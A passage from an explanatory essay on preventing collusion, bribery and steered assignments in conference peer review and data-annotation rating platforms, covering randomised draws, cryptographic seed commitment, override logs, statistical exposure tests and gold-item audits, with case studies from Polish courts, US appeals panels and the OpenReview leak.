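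Both preprints find large effects on the targeted papers and small ones on the conference as a whole, but their exact figures deserve little weight. The reviewers in *CABAL* inflated scores because Zhou and colleagues told them to, so the experiment can't show how often people would do so on their own. Its conference was also so small that an honest reviewer had about a 20% chance of getting a partner's paper, compared with 0.3% in the larger simulation. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* assumes the size of the penalty and the value of a publication, because no conference publishes the data needed to determine them.

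### Can partners still check on each other?

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* also tested random assignment, with the probability of any one pairing capped at 0.35. The success rate of the most sophisticated bidding strategy fell from 67% to 31%, and honest reviewers' assignments kept 96.8% of their match score. The preprint also claims that colluders can no longer enforce their deals, because they can't tell whether a partner who didn't get the paper bid and lost or never bid.

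Colluders could respond by ending the deal after a set number of misses in a row. A limit that is too low will end many loyal partnerships through bad luck, while one that is too high lets a partner skip the bidding and collect favours for years. When bids succeed 67% of the time, the limit has to lie between 2.06 and 5.96, so three, four or five misses would work. When bids succeed 31% of the time, the limit would have to be at least 6.19 and at most 5.42, so no limit works.

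Small changes to the assumptions would reverse this failure. The lower limit assumes that colluders accept a 10% chance of dropping a loyal partner. If they accepted 16%, a limit of five would work, because a loyal partner misses five times in a row with probability 0.69⁵ ≈ 15.6%. Slightly more patient colluders, with *δ* at 0.89 instead of 0.85, could use a limit of seven.

A partner may also be able to prove the attempt, for example with a screenshot of the bid. A miss is then clearly bad luck, and the deal only has to meet the earlier condition on *δ*. With a 31% success rate, the right-hand side of that condition is 0.41, still far below 0.85, so the deal still holds. Organisers can make screenshots less convincing by letting reviewers change their bids until the deadline and hiding the bids afterwards. Secret ballots protect against vote-buying similarly. Reviewers can still get around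 this measure by sharing their passwords.

The model considers fixed pairs, but members of a recruitment group can pool what they know. Suppose a reviewer owes favours to four people, and each bid independently has a 31% chance of success. A loyal member would get none of the four papers 23% of the time in one round, but only 5% of the time in two consecutive rounds. The group could therefore expel suspected cheats after two rounds.

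In a small pool, a colluding rater is assigned the submitter's items so often that a run of misses leaves little doubt that the rater has broken the deal. If a platform draws three raters from a queue of four, each rater gets 75% of the items even with a random draw, and a loyal partner misses two in a row only 6% of the time. Randomising is therefore better justified because it makes collusion succeed less often than because it makes the deal harder to enforce.

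Annotation differs because raters who are assigned items at random don't bid for them, so a colluding submitter has no hidden bid to check. The submitter can offer money to whichever rater receives the item and approves it, and pay after the verdict. New rounds may also come every day instead of every few months.

The platform has one advantage over a conference in that it needn't show submitters the individual verdicts. Suppose three raters judge a bad item by majority vote, one of them has taken a bribe, and each of the other two passes it 10.5% of the time. The item passes 20% of the time if the bribed rater approves it, and 1% of the time if that rater breaks the deal and rejects it. A submitter who sees only the majority decision will see a rejection 80% of the time even when the rater keeps the deal, and so can't tell whether to pay. Raters could again offer screenshots, so the platform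 should let them change a verdict for a while after entering it, so that a screenshot doesn't prove the final verdict.

### Rules against returned favours

A conference can forbid two authors from reviewing each other's papers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2022) studies the general version of this rule, which concerns *review cycles*. In a review cycle, each reviewer reviews a paper by the next, and the last reviews a paper by the first. In best-match assignments built from ICLR 2018 data, 40% of reviewers were in a cycle of two with 150 papers, and 32% with 900. All the reviewers were authors, so the shares would probably be lower at a conference that also recruits other people.

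Finding an assignment without short cycles is NP-hard, but Boehmer and colleagues wrote a fast approximate method that succeeded in every test. Forbidding cycles of three or four lowered the match score hardly more than forbidding cycles of two. Recruiting more authors as reviewers raised the share of papers in cycles.

Conferences now use such rules. Zhou and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by AAAI reporting evidence of coordinated bidding for its next conference. In response, AAAI (2026) banned cycles of two that result from mutual bids in its main assignment runs. It penalises other cycles of two in the matching and audits the reviews in any that remain. For its previous conference, AAAI gave each paper one "reciprocal" reviewer and two non-reciprocal ones in the first phase. If "reciprocal" means an author who reviews in return for submitting, the other two reviewers outnumbered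 that author on every paper. An annotation platform could likewise limit each panel to one rater who also submits items.

In the simulation in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, a ban on cycles of two lowered the success rate of simple pairs only from 31% to 26%. The effect is small because usually only one partner gets the other's paper, which creates no cycle, and the favour can be returned at the next conference. The ban also doesn't cover rings of three.

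Partitioning addresses a different form of cheating, in which reviewers mark down rival papers to help their own. The organisers split the authors into two groups, have each group review the other's papers, and accept the same number from each. Reviewers then can't affect whether their own papers are accepted. A random split can separate a paper from its best reviewers, so *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) chooses the groups to preserve match quality. However, two colluders in different groups can still trade reviews, and a random split puts about half of all pairs in different groups.

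The table compares the loss of match score on ICLR 2018 data. The partition figures come from *A Computational Method to Address Strategic Behavior in Peer Review*, a short account of the same work. The cap figure comes from the test by Jecmen and colleagues described earlier. The teams used different samples and workloads, so small differences mean little.

| Rule | Match score lost | What colluders can still do |
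|---|---|---|
| No cycles of two, exact method | Up to 0.8% | One-way favours, larger rings, cash |
| No cycles of two, fast method | About 3% | The same |
| Partition into well-chosen groups | 3.3–5.8% | Trade between groups, cash |
| Partition into random groups | 16–19% | The same |
| Cap of 0.5 on each pairing | 9.2% | Any deal, but each pairing succeeds at most half the time |

In annotation, partitions and bans on cycles matter only where raters also submit items, as when contractors write model answers and check each other's work. Two busy contractors will probably judge each other many times in a month, so a strict ban on cycles is impractical. A platform could instead form three groups and send the first group's items to the second, the second's to the third and the third's to the first. No two people could then trade favours directly, but only a third of the pool could judge each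 item.

### Raters who agree on their answers

Raters can also collude with one another, for instance by sharing verdicts in a chat group to save work. If three members of the group sit on the same panel and copy the first verdict, the panel gives only one independent verdict. A bad item in the running example then passes 10.5% of the time instead of 3%.

Some payment schemes encourage this by rewarding agreement. When a platform doesn't know the correct labels, it can pay raters for matching a colleague's answer. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a bonus that allows for agreement by chance. Two raters judge one item in common and several others separately. If they pass shares *x* and *y* of their separate items, the bonus is proportional to

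(1 if they agree on the common item, otherwise 0) − *xy* − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

Raters who pass everything always agree, but the formula subtracts 1, so they score 0. An appendix describes a more effective scheme, in which raters arrange in advance to pass even-numbered items and reject odd-numbered ones. They also always agree, but each passes only half the items, so the formula subtracts ½ and they score ½. This is the highest possible score for two raters with equal pass rates. If half the items are good and two honest raters are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of items and score 0.32, which is less than the colluding raters score without assessing any items.

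To prevent this, Liu and Chen propose assigning items to raters at random, so that any two raters share only some items, and shuffling the item numbers separately for each rater. An item that is even for one rater will then be odd for the other about half the time. Colluders who follow the rule will agree only as often as they would by chance, and their average bonus will be zero.

The argument is theoretical and covers only rules based on item numbers. Raters could instead agree to pass any item whose first word has an even number of letters. Shuffling would not affect this rule, since the raters would still see the same text. Gold items can expose such a rule because its verdicts are unrelated to the correct labels.

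### How much of the pool an attacker needs

One person who runs many rater accounts needs no partner and has nobody to trust. Let *h* be the share of eligible accounts the attacker controls, and *q* the chance that any other rater passes the bad item. The attacker's accounts always pass it, so a randomly drawn account does so with probability

*r* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*.

A majority of three passes the item if exactly two accounts approve it, which has probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), or if all three do, which has probability *r*³. The total is

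3*r*² − 2*r*³.

If no other rater would pass the item, *r* equals *h*. An attacker with 10% of the accounts then succeeds 2.8% of the time, and needs half the accounts for a 50% chance. Solving the formula for *h* gives the share of accounts needed for a given chance of success.

| Chance that the bad item passes | Share needed if no other rater passes it | Share needed if the others pass it 10.5% of the time |
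|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% |

An attacker's odds depend on their share of the particular queue from which the platform draws raters. Holding 10% of a queue of 200 raters takes 20 accounts, but in a queue of four, an attacker with only two accounts wins at least half the time, because both accounts sit on half of all possible panels of three.

An attacker can also increase their share of the draw by keeping their accounts available. Suppose the attacker has 10 accounts out of 100 and keeps them free at all times, while each of the other 90 raters is free a fifth of the time. If the platform draws only from free raters, it draws from about 28 on average, and 10 of them belong to the attacker. The attacker's chance of success rises from 2.8% to about 29%, even if no other rater would pass the item. Drawing from the full list of raters prevents this.

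The platform can make it harder to create multiple accounts by verifying identities and checking for shared bank details, devices or internet addresses. It can then treat linked accounts as one group and use the sampler described earlier to allow at most one account from each group on a panel. The attacker's account then needs another rater's vote to pass an item, so the limit works best when the other raters are strict. When the other raters pass the item 10.5% of the time, a panel that includes the attacker's account passes it 20% of the time, compared with 3% for a panel without it.

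An attacker can get the same result without owning any accounts by paying members of a chat group. If 10% of the pool would approve an item for money, those raters count towards *h* just as fake accounts do. They are separate people with separate bank details, so identity checks won't link them, and the platform has to detect them from their verdicts.

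## Checking that the draw was random and stayed secret

Random draws, caps and limits on panels work only if the platform makes the draw it describes and nobody learns the result too early. Macfarlane (2024), writing about American federal courts, says random assignment guarantees that judges can't pull a particular case onto their docket and that parties can't choose their judge. An annotation platform also has to guard against the employee who runs the software. An auditor therefore needs to check both whether anyone could predict, rig or see the draw and whether the recorded assignments look random. A rigged draw can leave ordinary-looking totals if the attacker needs only one item approved, and even a perfectly random draw gives little protection once the submitter knows the rater's name.

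### Committing to a seed before items arrive

Software generates random numbers from a *seed*, a starting number that determines all the later ones. Anyone who knows the seed, the list of raters and the sampling program can work out every assignment in advance. An insider who can choose the seed after seeing the items can try seeds until the result suits them. Steering an item to one chosen rater out of 100 takes about 100 tries on average, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

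The platform can rule this out by committing to the seed in advance. It needs a *hash function*, a program that turns any file into a short code. The code is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file or to find two files with the same code. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before it accepts any items, the platform generates a long random seed, keeps it secret and publishes its hash.
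2. When intake closes, the platform freezes the list of items, eligible raters and assignment probabilities, and publishes a hash of that list as well.
3. It waits for a public random number that it can't influence, such as the next lottery result.
4. The software combines the secret seed, the public number and each item's number into one value, and uses that value to draw the rater.
5. Once the verdicts are in, the platform gives the seed and the frozen list to an auditor, who checks both hashes and repeats every draw.

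The secret seed and the public number protect against different people. If the draw used only the secret seed, an insider who knew it could tell a friend to submit an item as number 417, which would go to a lenient rater. If the draw used only the public number, anyone with the rater list could work out the assignments as soon as the lottery result appeared. With both, nobody can predict the draw before step 3, and only people who hold the seed can work it out afterwards.

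The auditor has to treat a missing seed as a failed audit, because otherwise the platform could falsely claim to have lost the seeds of inconvenient batches. A daily lottery is too slow for a platform that assigns items as they arrive, but some public services publish a new random number at least once a minute. The platform can use the first number published after it has frozen the item and its rater list.

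### Checking one draw without exposing the rest

Revealing the seed exposes every draw in the batch, even if the auditor is investigating only one complaint. A *verifiable random function* avoids this problem. The platform holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each item, it uses the secret key to compute a random-looking value and a proof. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the value is correct for that item, but can't compute the value for any other item.

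One version uses the arithmetic of RSA, a common encryption method. In a toy example, suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and hashing the item's number together with the public random number gives 5. The platform raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as its proof. The platform then hashes the proof to select the rater. To check the proof, the auditor cubes 14 to get 2,744, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 5, which matches the original hash. No other number from 0 to 32 gives 5, so the platform can't substitute another proof to get a different rater. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows how to find the secret key from the public key in a reasonable time.

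To check one draw, the auditor also needs that item's list of eligible raters. If the platform hashed each item's list separately, with random padding so that nobody can test guesses against the hash, it can reveal that list and keep the others secret.

Whoever holds the key can still work out every assignment once the public number appears. The platform should keep the key away from staff who deal with submitters, ideally on a separate machine used only for the draw. Neither method can show that the frozen list was compiled honestly. If 10 of 100 raters are lenient, an insider who leaves 50 strict raters off the list raises the lenient share from 10% to 20%, and the draw will still pass every cryptographic check.

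### Who may override a draw

Since January 2018, Poland's Ministry of Justice has used software called SLPS to assign court cases to judges. The ministry at first refused to explain how it worked. Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) recounts a four-year lawsuit that ended with the ministry publishing 46 pages on the algorithm. An engineer who reviewed them for the foundation understood the procedure well enough to rewrite it, but he pointed out that someone could still run modified code or repeat a draw until the desired judge came up. He thought people could fully trust the system only if its inputs and source of randomness were public too, and he suggested using lottery results or share prices as the source. A control labelled "Exclude from the draw" also disturbed him, because the document did not explain who operated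 it or under what rules.

Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that a court refused to release the algorithm's source code. DELab's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information* quotes Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which found that the project had not achieved random and even allocation by the end of the audit because some functions were unfinished.

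The most serious accusation came from the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, who cited IT specialists for the claim that one person in the ministry could decide which judge got which case (300polityka, *Żurek*, 2025). He was promoting his own reform at the time, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Under his reform, the software draws only the reporting judge, and the head of the department picks the other two under a set procedure. The effect depends on how much choice that procedure leaves. In the running example of 100 raters, a manager free to put two lenient raters on every panel of three would get 41% of bad items through, compared with 3% when the platform draws all three.

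An insider can also intervene before the draw. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* describes how a Warsaw court's governing body took cases away from a judge and SLPS drew replacements. TVN24's *Sprawa odsunięcia sędzi. Opinia rzecznika TSUE* adds that the judge had asked to give up the cases, about 100 in all, and that most of them then went to one colleague. The governing body gave no reasons. In March 2026 Dean Spielmann, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that EU law does not allow such withdrawals without criteria and reasons, even if the judge consents, since superiors might have pressed her to do so. He accepted the random draw itself, and thought that publishing the algorithm and the draw reports made it transparent enough without the source code.

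Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court ruled on 15 October 2026 that a court composed in this way still counts as independent and impartial. The Court added that SLPS should run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. EU Law Radar points out that when someone wrongly removes the first judge, the new draw makes the result look like chance, a problem that applies to any lottery.

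People may also override a random assignment because they believe it is right to do so. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's article *How fair are appellate panel selections* reports that Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of a federal appeals court in the American South in the 1960s, arranged three-judge panels so that each had a majority of at least two liberal judges, to make sure that courts enforced desegregation. A platform can't judge its operators' motives from the log, so it should apply the same procedure to all of them.

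A reasonable procedure lets an operator remove a rater for one of a few listed reasons, with a second person's approval, but never name the replacement, who comes from a new draw. For each override, the log should contain:

- the original draw, including the rater who lost the item
- who asked for the change, who approved it and why
- whether the rater had already opened the item or entered a verdict
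- the new draw and its list of eligible raters

An attacker who can remove raters has a better chance of getting a lenient one. If 10% of the pool is lenient, an operator who can discard three results has a 34% chance of getting a lenient rater, and one who can discard nine has a 65% chance. The platform should therefore limit the number of overrides per item and compare how operators use them.

Each new entry can include the hash of the one before it, so that changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the platform sends the latest hash to an outside party every day, it can't rewrite earlier days' entries without that party noticing.

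### What changes when the attacker sees the draw

Hajaj and Vorobeychik (2017), in *Adversarial Task Allocation*, studied how the best assignment depends on what the attacker knows. In their model, a defender assigns tasks to workers whose accuracy is known. The attacker then disables or corrupts one worker, and the defender loses all of that worker's tasks.

If the attacker knows the policy but not the outcome, the defender can do no better than draw one worker at random and give that worker all the tasks. Each worker's chance of being drawn is inversely proportional to their accuracy, so the attacker gains equally from hitting any worker in the draw. Suppose three workers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Their chances of getting all 100 tasks are then 28%, 31% and 41%, and the defender can expect 49.7 correct answers after the attack. A fixed split of 28, 31 and 41 tasks does almost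 as well, leaving 49.4 correct answers if the attacker hits the first worker, who is the best target.

| Assignment of 100 tasks | Correct answers if the attacker knows only the policy | Correct answers if the attacker sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| One worker drawn for everything | 49.7 | 0 |
| Separate draw for each task, with the same chances | 49.7 | About 46 |
| Fixed split | 49.4 | 49.4 |

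In simulations by Hajaj and Vorobeychik, the random policy was always less than 3% better than the best fixed split, and the gap narrowed as the number of tasks grew. They conclude that a defender who is unsure what the attacker can see should use the fixed split. The zero in the table is there because their random policy assigns every task to one worker. They did not test separate draws. The middle row comes from a calculation under the same assumptions, and it shows that the leak does much less damage with separate draws.

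*Adversarial Task Assignment* (Hajaj and Vorobeychik, 2018) extended the model to workers with limited capacity and an attacker who sees the assignment and attacks several of them. When all tasks are equally valuable, the best plan still gives each task to one worker. When their values differ, it can be better to put several workers on the most valuable task and leave other tasks undone. Suppose there are two workers, two tasks worth 1 and 10, and an attacker who can attack one worker. If each worker takes one task, the attacker can target the worker on the more valuable task, leaving the defender with at most 1. If both work on the more valuable task, the defender can still get 10 from the other worker.

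The attacker in both papers wants to do as much damage as possible and doesn't mind which tasks fail. An attacker who instead wants one particular bad item approved would know exactly whom to bribe under a fixed split. The random draw is still right for this case, but it depends heavily on secrecy. In the pool of 100, an attacker who can't see which three raters are on the panel has to bribe about 44 for an even chance of a majority, but one who can see the panel needs to bribe only two of its members to guarantee it.

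### When reviewers' names leaked

This kind of secrecy failed in November 2025 at OpenReview, the conference management system. ICLR (2025) describes a software bug that let outsiders look up the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the senior people who recommend a decision on each paper. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after ICLR's organisers learned of it on 27 November, but someone had already collected and shared the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference. Another person posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. The organisers heard of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that third parties had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. They also received reports that people might have known of the bug since 11 November.

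The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided it would create too much work. Instead, they froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored all reviews and scores to their state at the start of the discussion period. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) confirms that threats and collusion attempts made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores. Neither statement gives the number of scores that changed because of the leak.

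The same bug did much less harm to ACL Rolling Review. According to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), nearly all its reviews were already final, so the leak could have influenced only a few late ones. Leaked names are most useful to an attacker between the draw and the final verdict. That interval can be short in annotation, because raters often finish an item within minutes of opening it. A platform can keep it short by not naming the rater, even internally, until the item is ready to open. The platform should also timestamp and store each version of a verdict, as ICLR could not have restored the earlier reviews without such a record. After a leak, it can redraw the raters for items still open and restore verdicts that changed during the exposure.

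If a table of raters and their verdicts leaks, attackers can learn who is lenient, and the platform can't undo that. Detecting the leak early at least limits how much gets out. The platform can log everyone who looks up an assignment and plant a few false records with contact addresses it monitors. Nobody has an honest reason to write to those addresses, so any message to one suggests a leak.

### The exposure test

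Even when the cryptographic records are in order, someone may be steering items in another way, for example by getting strict raters to return them. The auditor can look for the effect of steering with an *exposure test*, which compares the number of each submitter's items that reached lenient raters with the number expected from the draw log. The auditor must identify the lenient raters from other evidence, such as gold items, because the test would be circular if raters were called lenient for approving that submitter's items.

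Let *π*ᵢ be the chance, according to the log, that item *i* goes to any of the lenient raters. If each item has its own independent draw, the expected count is the sum of all the *π*ᵢ, and its standard deviation is

√(Σᵢ *π*ᵢ(1 − *π*ᵢ)).

If a submitter has 200 items and each has a 10% chance of going to a lenient rater, the expected count is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. A count of 35 would be 3.5 standard deviations above that. A fair draw would produce 35 or more about once in 1,300 times, so this count is strong evidence against a submitter whom the auditor already had reason to check.

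The expected count has to come from the log, because the pool-wide average can be badly misleading. If a contractor writes in a language with four raters, one of them lenient, a random draw should send that rater a quarter of the contractor's items, or 50 out of 200. If the expected count were based on the pool-wide average of 10%, an honest contractor would appear to be seven standard deviations above it.

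The exposure test is weak against an attacker who steers only a few items. Someone who submits 200 items and steers five of them to lenient raters will have about 24.5 hits on average, which is only about one standard deviation above normal. The test is better at finding people who steer items routinely than at protecting one important item. To protect a single item, the auditor has to rely on the records of the draw.

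### Batches and permutation tests

The formula assumes a separate draw for every item. If raters receive whole batches, the number of hits varies much more. Suppose the contractor's 200 items go out in ten batches of 20. The expected number of hits is still 20, but if two batches go to lenient raters, the count is 40. By the formula, that is 4.7 standard deviations above the expected number, yet two or more of the ten batches will go to lenient raters 26% of the time by chance. The auditor should count each batch as one draw.

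Workload limits and rules about who can share a panel also link the draws. The simplest solution is to run the platform's own sampler again many times, using the logged lists and probabilities, and to count how often the submitter gets at least as many hits as in reality. If *b* of *B* simulated draws do so, the *p*-value, the chance of such a result from a fair draw, is estimated as

(*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

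When the log lacks reliable probabilities, the auditor can use a *permutation test*, which shuffles who judged what while keeping the items and the raters' workloads the same. Suppose lenient raters judged two items in a queue of six, and those two were the only items one submitter sent in. There are 15 ways to choose which two items go to lenient raters, and only one gives them both of this submitter's items, so the *p*-value is 1/15, or about 7%. For larger queues, a computer tries a random selection of shuffles.

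In a permutation test, the auditor should shuffle raters only in ways the real assignment rules allowed. This means swapping raters only between items in the same language, topic and period, and moving each batch as a unit. A permutation test within each queue can't detect a submitter who chose the queue by mislabelling the item, so the auditor has to check the labels separately.

### Testing many accounts at once

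A result that is rare for one account will turn up somewhere among thousands. If each of ten items has a 10% chance of going to a lenient rater, the chance that four or more do is 0.013. A platform that flags every account with four or more such hits would therefore wrongly flag about 13 of every 1,000 honest accounts of this size. The contractor with 35 hits out of 200 is also less suspicious if the auditor found that account by searching 1,000 like it, since fair draws would produce about 0.8 accounts with that many hits, on average.

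The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 accounts below 5%, the auditor flags only *p*-values of 0.00005 or less. The contractor with 200 items would then need 39 hits to be flagged, and the account with ten items would need seven. An auditor who uses simulation needs at least 19,999 runs, because with fewer the formula above can't give a value that small.

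If a flag leads only to a closer look, a milder method makes more sense. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged accounts. To keep that share at 10% with 1,000 accounts, the auditor ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than its rank times 0.0001, and flags the account with that value and all those ranked before it. For example, if ten accounts have values of 0.001 or less, the procedure flags all ten, and about one of them may be innocent.

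Testing every pair of submitter and rater involves far more comparisons. If an honest submitter's 200 items are assigned at random among 100 raters, each rater should get about two of them. The probability that a given rater gets at least ten is only 0.00004, but 1,000 such submitters make 100,000 pairs, so about four pairs will reach ten by chance.

### How random are American appeals panels?

Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, ran similar tests on 10,364 three-judge panels from the 12 regional appeals courts over five years. For each court, they simulated random panels 100,000 times, based on which judges had sat and how often. They then compared the number of Republican-appointed judges on the real and simulated panels.

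Four of the 12 courts differed from the simulations at a *p*-value below 0.1. If all 12 drew at random, the chance of four or more doing so would be less than 3%. The clearest case was the Ninth Circuit, which had 505 panels without a Republican appointee, compared with a predicted 442, and 900 with exactly one, compared with a predicted 999.

An earlier draft of the study was criticised on points that would also matter in an annotation audit. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014), in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft*, noted that it reported a problem with a court if any of 12 tests gave a p-value below 0.1. If the tests are independent, a fair court fails at least one of them 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). More than eight of the 12 courts would therefore be expected to fail by chance, and the draft had found only seven that did.

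Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein also objected that the draft counted some panels several times. In some courts, a single draw assigns the same three judges to sit together for several days, much as a single draw can assign a rater a whole batch of items. The published study uses one main test per court and adds a second analysis that excludes panels that had sat together in the previous week. That leaves 6,675 panels, and only two courts have p-values below 0.1. After a Bonferroni correction for 12 courts, the Ninth Circuit's result remains significant in the main analysis, but no court's result is significant in the second. The evidence that some court departed from a strictly random draw is therefore fairly sensitive to what counts as one draw.

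Statistical tests also can't identify the reason for a departure from randomness. Chilton and Levy had no reason to suspect anything improper, and list ordinary causes such as holidays, senior judges' preferences, conflicts of interest and the need to space out sittings. Levy, in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, argues that courts can have valid reasons to depart from randomness. SCAN's *Are panels really random?* (2017), a blog post on the same research, quotes the finding that no two of the five courts studied assigned panels in quite the same way. An annotation platform has equally good reasons to excuse a rater who is ill or overworked. If it logs those reasons and also leaves such raters out of the simulated draws, their absences won't look like steering.

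### Skips, reassignments and timeouts

Chilton and Levy could see only which judges actually sat, because they could not recover the original panels for every court. If a judge stepped aside and was replaced, the data contained only the substitute. An annotation platform can avoid this limitation by logging every step between the first draw and the verdict, including skips, expired deadlines, manual reassignments and items that the submitter withdrew.

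The auditor can then test the stages separately. Suppose the contractor with 35 hits out of 200 drew lenient raters in 20 of the first draws, exactly as expected. The random-number generator looks fine. Suppose also that 40 items first assigned to strict raters were later reassigned, 15 of them to lenient raters. If the replacement draws were fair, only about four should have gone to lenient raters, and the chance of 15 or more is roughly four in a million. The problem is therefore in the reassignments, and the override log should name the people who made them.

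A less sinister explanation is that strict raters skip this contractor's items more often than lenient raters do. The auditor can check whether similar items from other submitters also go disproportionately to lenient raters after skips. If they do, the platform needs a better rule for skipping, and the contractor may have done nothing wrong.

The log should also include withdrawn items, because omitting them can make a fair draw look biased. Suppose 20 of 200 items go to lenient raters and 180 to strict ones, and a submitter who learns the assignments withdraws half of the 180. A log of only finished items would then show 20 of 110 going to lenient raters, or 18%, although every draw was fair and the true share was 10%. If the log includes the withdrawals, the auditor can see that they were all items assigned to strict raters, which suggests that the assignments had leaked.

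## Auditing the raters' decisions

To run the exposure test, the platform needs a list of lenient raters, which it can only compile by checking verdicts. It would have to check them even if nobody were steering items, because a fair draw still sends some bad items to lenient raters and some to bribed ones. To check verdicts, the platform can hide gold items among the ordinary work, send finished items to a second rater, or fit a statistical model that separates each rater's strictness from the quality of the items.

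### What random assignment adds

A rater's overall pass rate depends on the items as well as the rater. Suppose all raters pass 90% of good items, and strict raters pass 5% of bad ones. A strict rater will pass 86% of all items if 5% of them are bad, but only 56% if 40% are bad. When the platform draws raters at random, raters in the same stratum receive roughly the same mix of items, so a large difference in their pass rates must come from the raters.

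Small differences can still arise by chance. If a rater judges *n* items and passes a share *p* of them, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 200 items and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error of a rater's pass rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. If a fifth of all items are bad, a strict rater will pass 73% of items on average, and a lenient rater who passes 60% of bad items will pass 84%. The 11-point gap is nearly four standard errors, so 200 items are enough to detect it. If only 2% of items are bad, the gap shrinks to 1.1 points, and a rater would have to judge more than 10,000 items before it was as easy to detect.

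If the platform weights the draw by match score, specialists receive different items from everyone else. Auditors can correct comparisons between raters for this by using the draw log to weight each verdict by the inverse of its assignment probability. A verdict on an item that had a 2% chance of reaching the rater then counts ten times as much as one on an item that had a 20% chance. The correction fails for items that had no chance of reaching the rater, and a few very unlikely pairings can dominate the result. Skipping also distorts the comparison, because raters who decline difficult items are left with easier ones.

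### Gold items

With gold items, the platform decides how many bad items each rater sees. Suppose it hides among each rater's items ten that the guidelines plainly forbid, and flags anyone who passes three or more of them. If strict raters pass 5% of such items and lenient raters pass 60%, this test wrongly flags about 1.2% of strict raters and misses about 1.2% of lenient ones. In the pool of 100 raters, it will on average flag 9.9 of the ten lenient raters and one of the 90 strict ones.

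The share of strict raters among those flagged depends on how common leniency is. If only one rater in 100 were lenient, about half of the flagged raters would be strict. Repeating the test adds false alarms. A strict rater who takes it every month has a 13% chance of being flagged at least once within a year.

Ten items are also too few to detect milder leniency reliably. A rater who passes 20% of bad items does so four times as often as a strict colleague, but the test flags such a rater only 32% of the time. If the platform used 50 bad gold items and flagged anyone who passed seven or more, it would catch 90% of these raters and wrongly flag 1.2% of strict ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That would be about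 14 for a rater with 200 items and 100 for one with 10,000. Some gold items should be good ones, since otherwise a rater could pass the test by rejecting everything.

Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a working system for three annotators who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 recordings contains three gold items that doctors or other trusted staff have already annotated. The software saves a copy of the trusted answer when a gold item enters a batch, so a later correction can't change a score that the annotator has already received. Khan chose gold items over measuring agreement because all three annotators could mishear the same word and still agree perfectly. Sachdeva and Boudol found a related problem with language models, which agreed closely on a question about violence even though the question's answer options didn't work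 as an ordered scale.

Good gold items are harder to find for preference data, because two sensible people may choose different answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that gold items should have certain answers and look like ordinary items. They selected the pairs for which a reward model's confidence was highest, then tested them with 90 annotators. For comparison, some annotators got questions that openly told them which option to select. Annotators who answered every gold item correctly did better on ordinary items than those who missed one, and this gap was larger for the disguised gold items than for the open instructions.

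The drawback of choosing items with certain answers is that they are usually easy. An attacker will tend to submit borderline items, and a rater who rejects every plainly forbidden item may still be lenient on borderline ones.

Raters may also aim for the pass mark. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who earns a bonus for passing the gold test and prefers to put in less effort. As the test becomes more precise, the annotator can safely work less and stay just above the mark. In the model, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items. By that formula, raising the number of gold items from 10 to 100 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 4.5.

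### When raters recognise the gold

A gold set is small, so its items are reused. If two raters each see ten of 50 gold items, they will have two in common on average. On a platform that shows each ordinary item to only one rater, any item both have seen must be gold.

Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a browser plug-in and a shared server that let a group of workers make such comparisons automatically. The attack still worked when the platform randomised its gold items or generated them by program. Workers who used the tool spent more time on the suspected gold items but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. This result is reassuring about workers who only want to keep their jobs, but a bribed rater could judge the gold items strictly and still pass the one item they were bribed to approve.

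The test is weaker even if raters recognise only some of the gold items. A lenient rater who recognises half of the bad gold items, and judges those as a strict rater would, avoids being flagged under the three-in-ten limit 32% of the time instead of 1.2%.

If the platform has a steady supply of gold items, it can retire each one after a few uses. In Khan's system, every call that trusted staff annotate in full becomes a potential gold item, so the set grows without extra work. The platform can also send some ordinary items to several raters, so that a repeated item isn't necessarily gold. If a rater does very well on gold items but a second rater often overturns their verdicts on ordinary ones, the first rater has probably learned to tell which items are gold.

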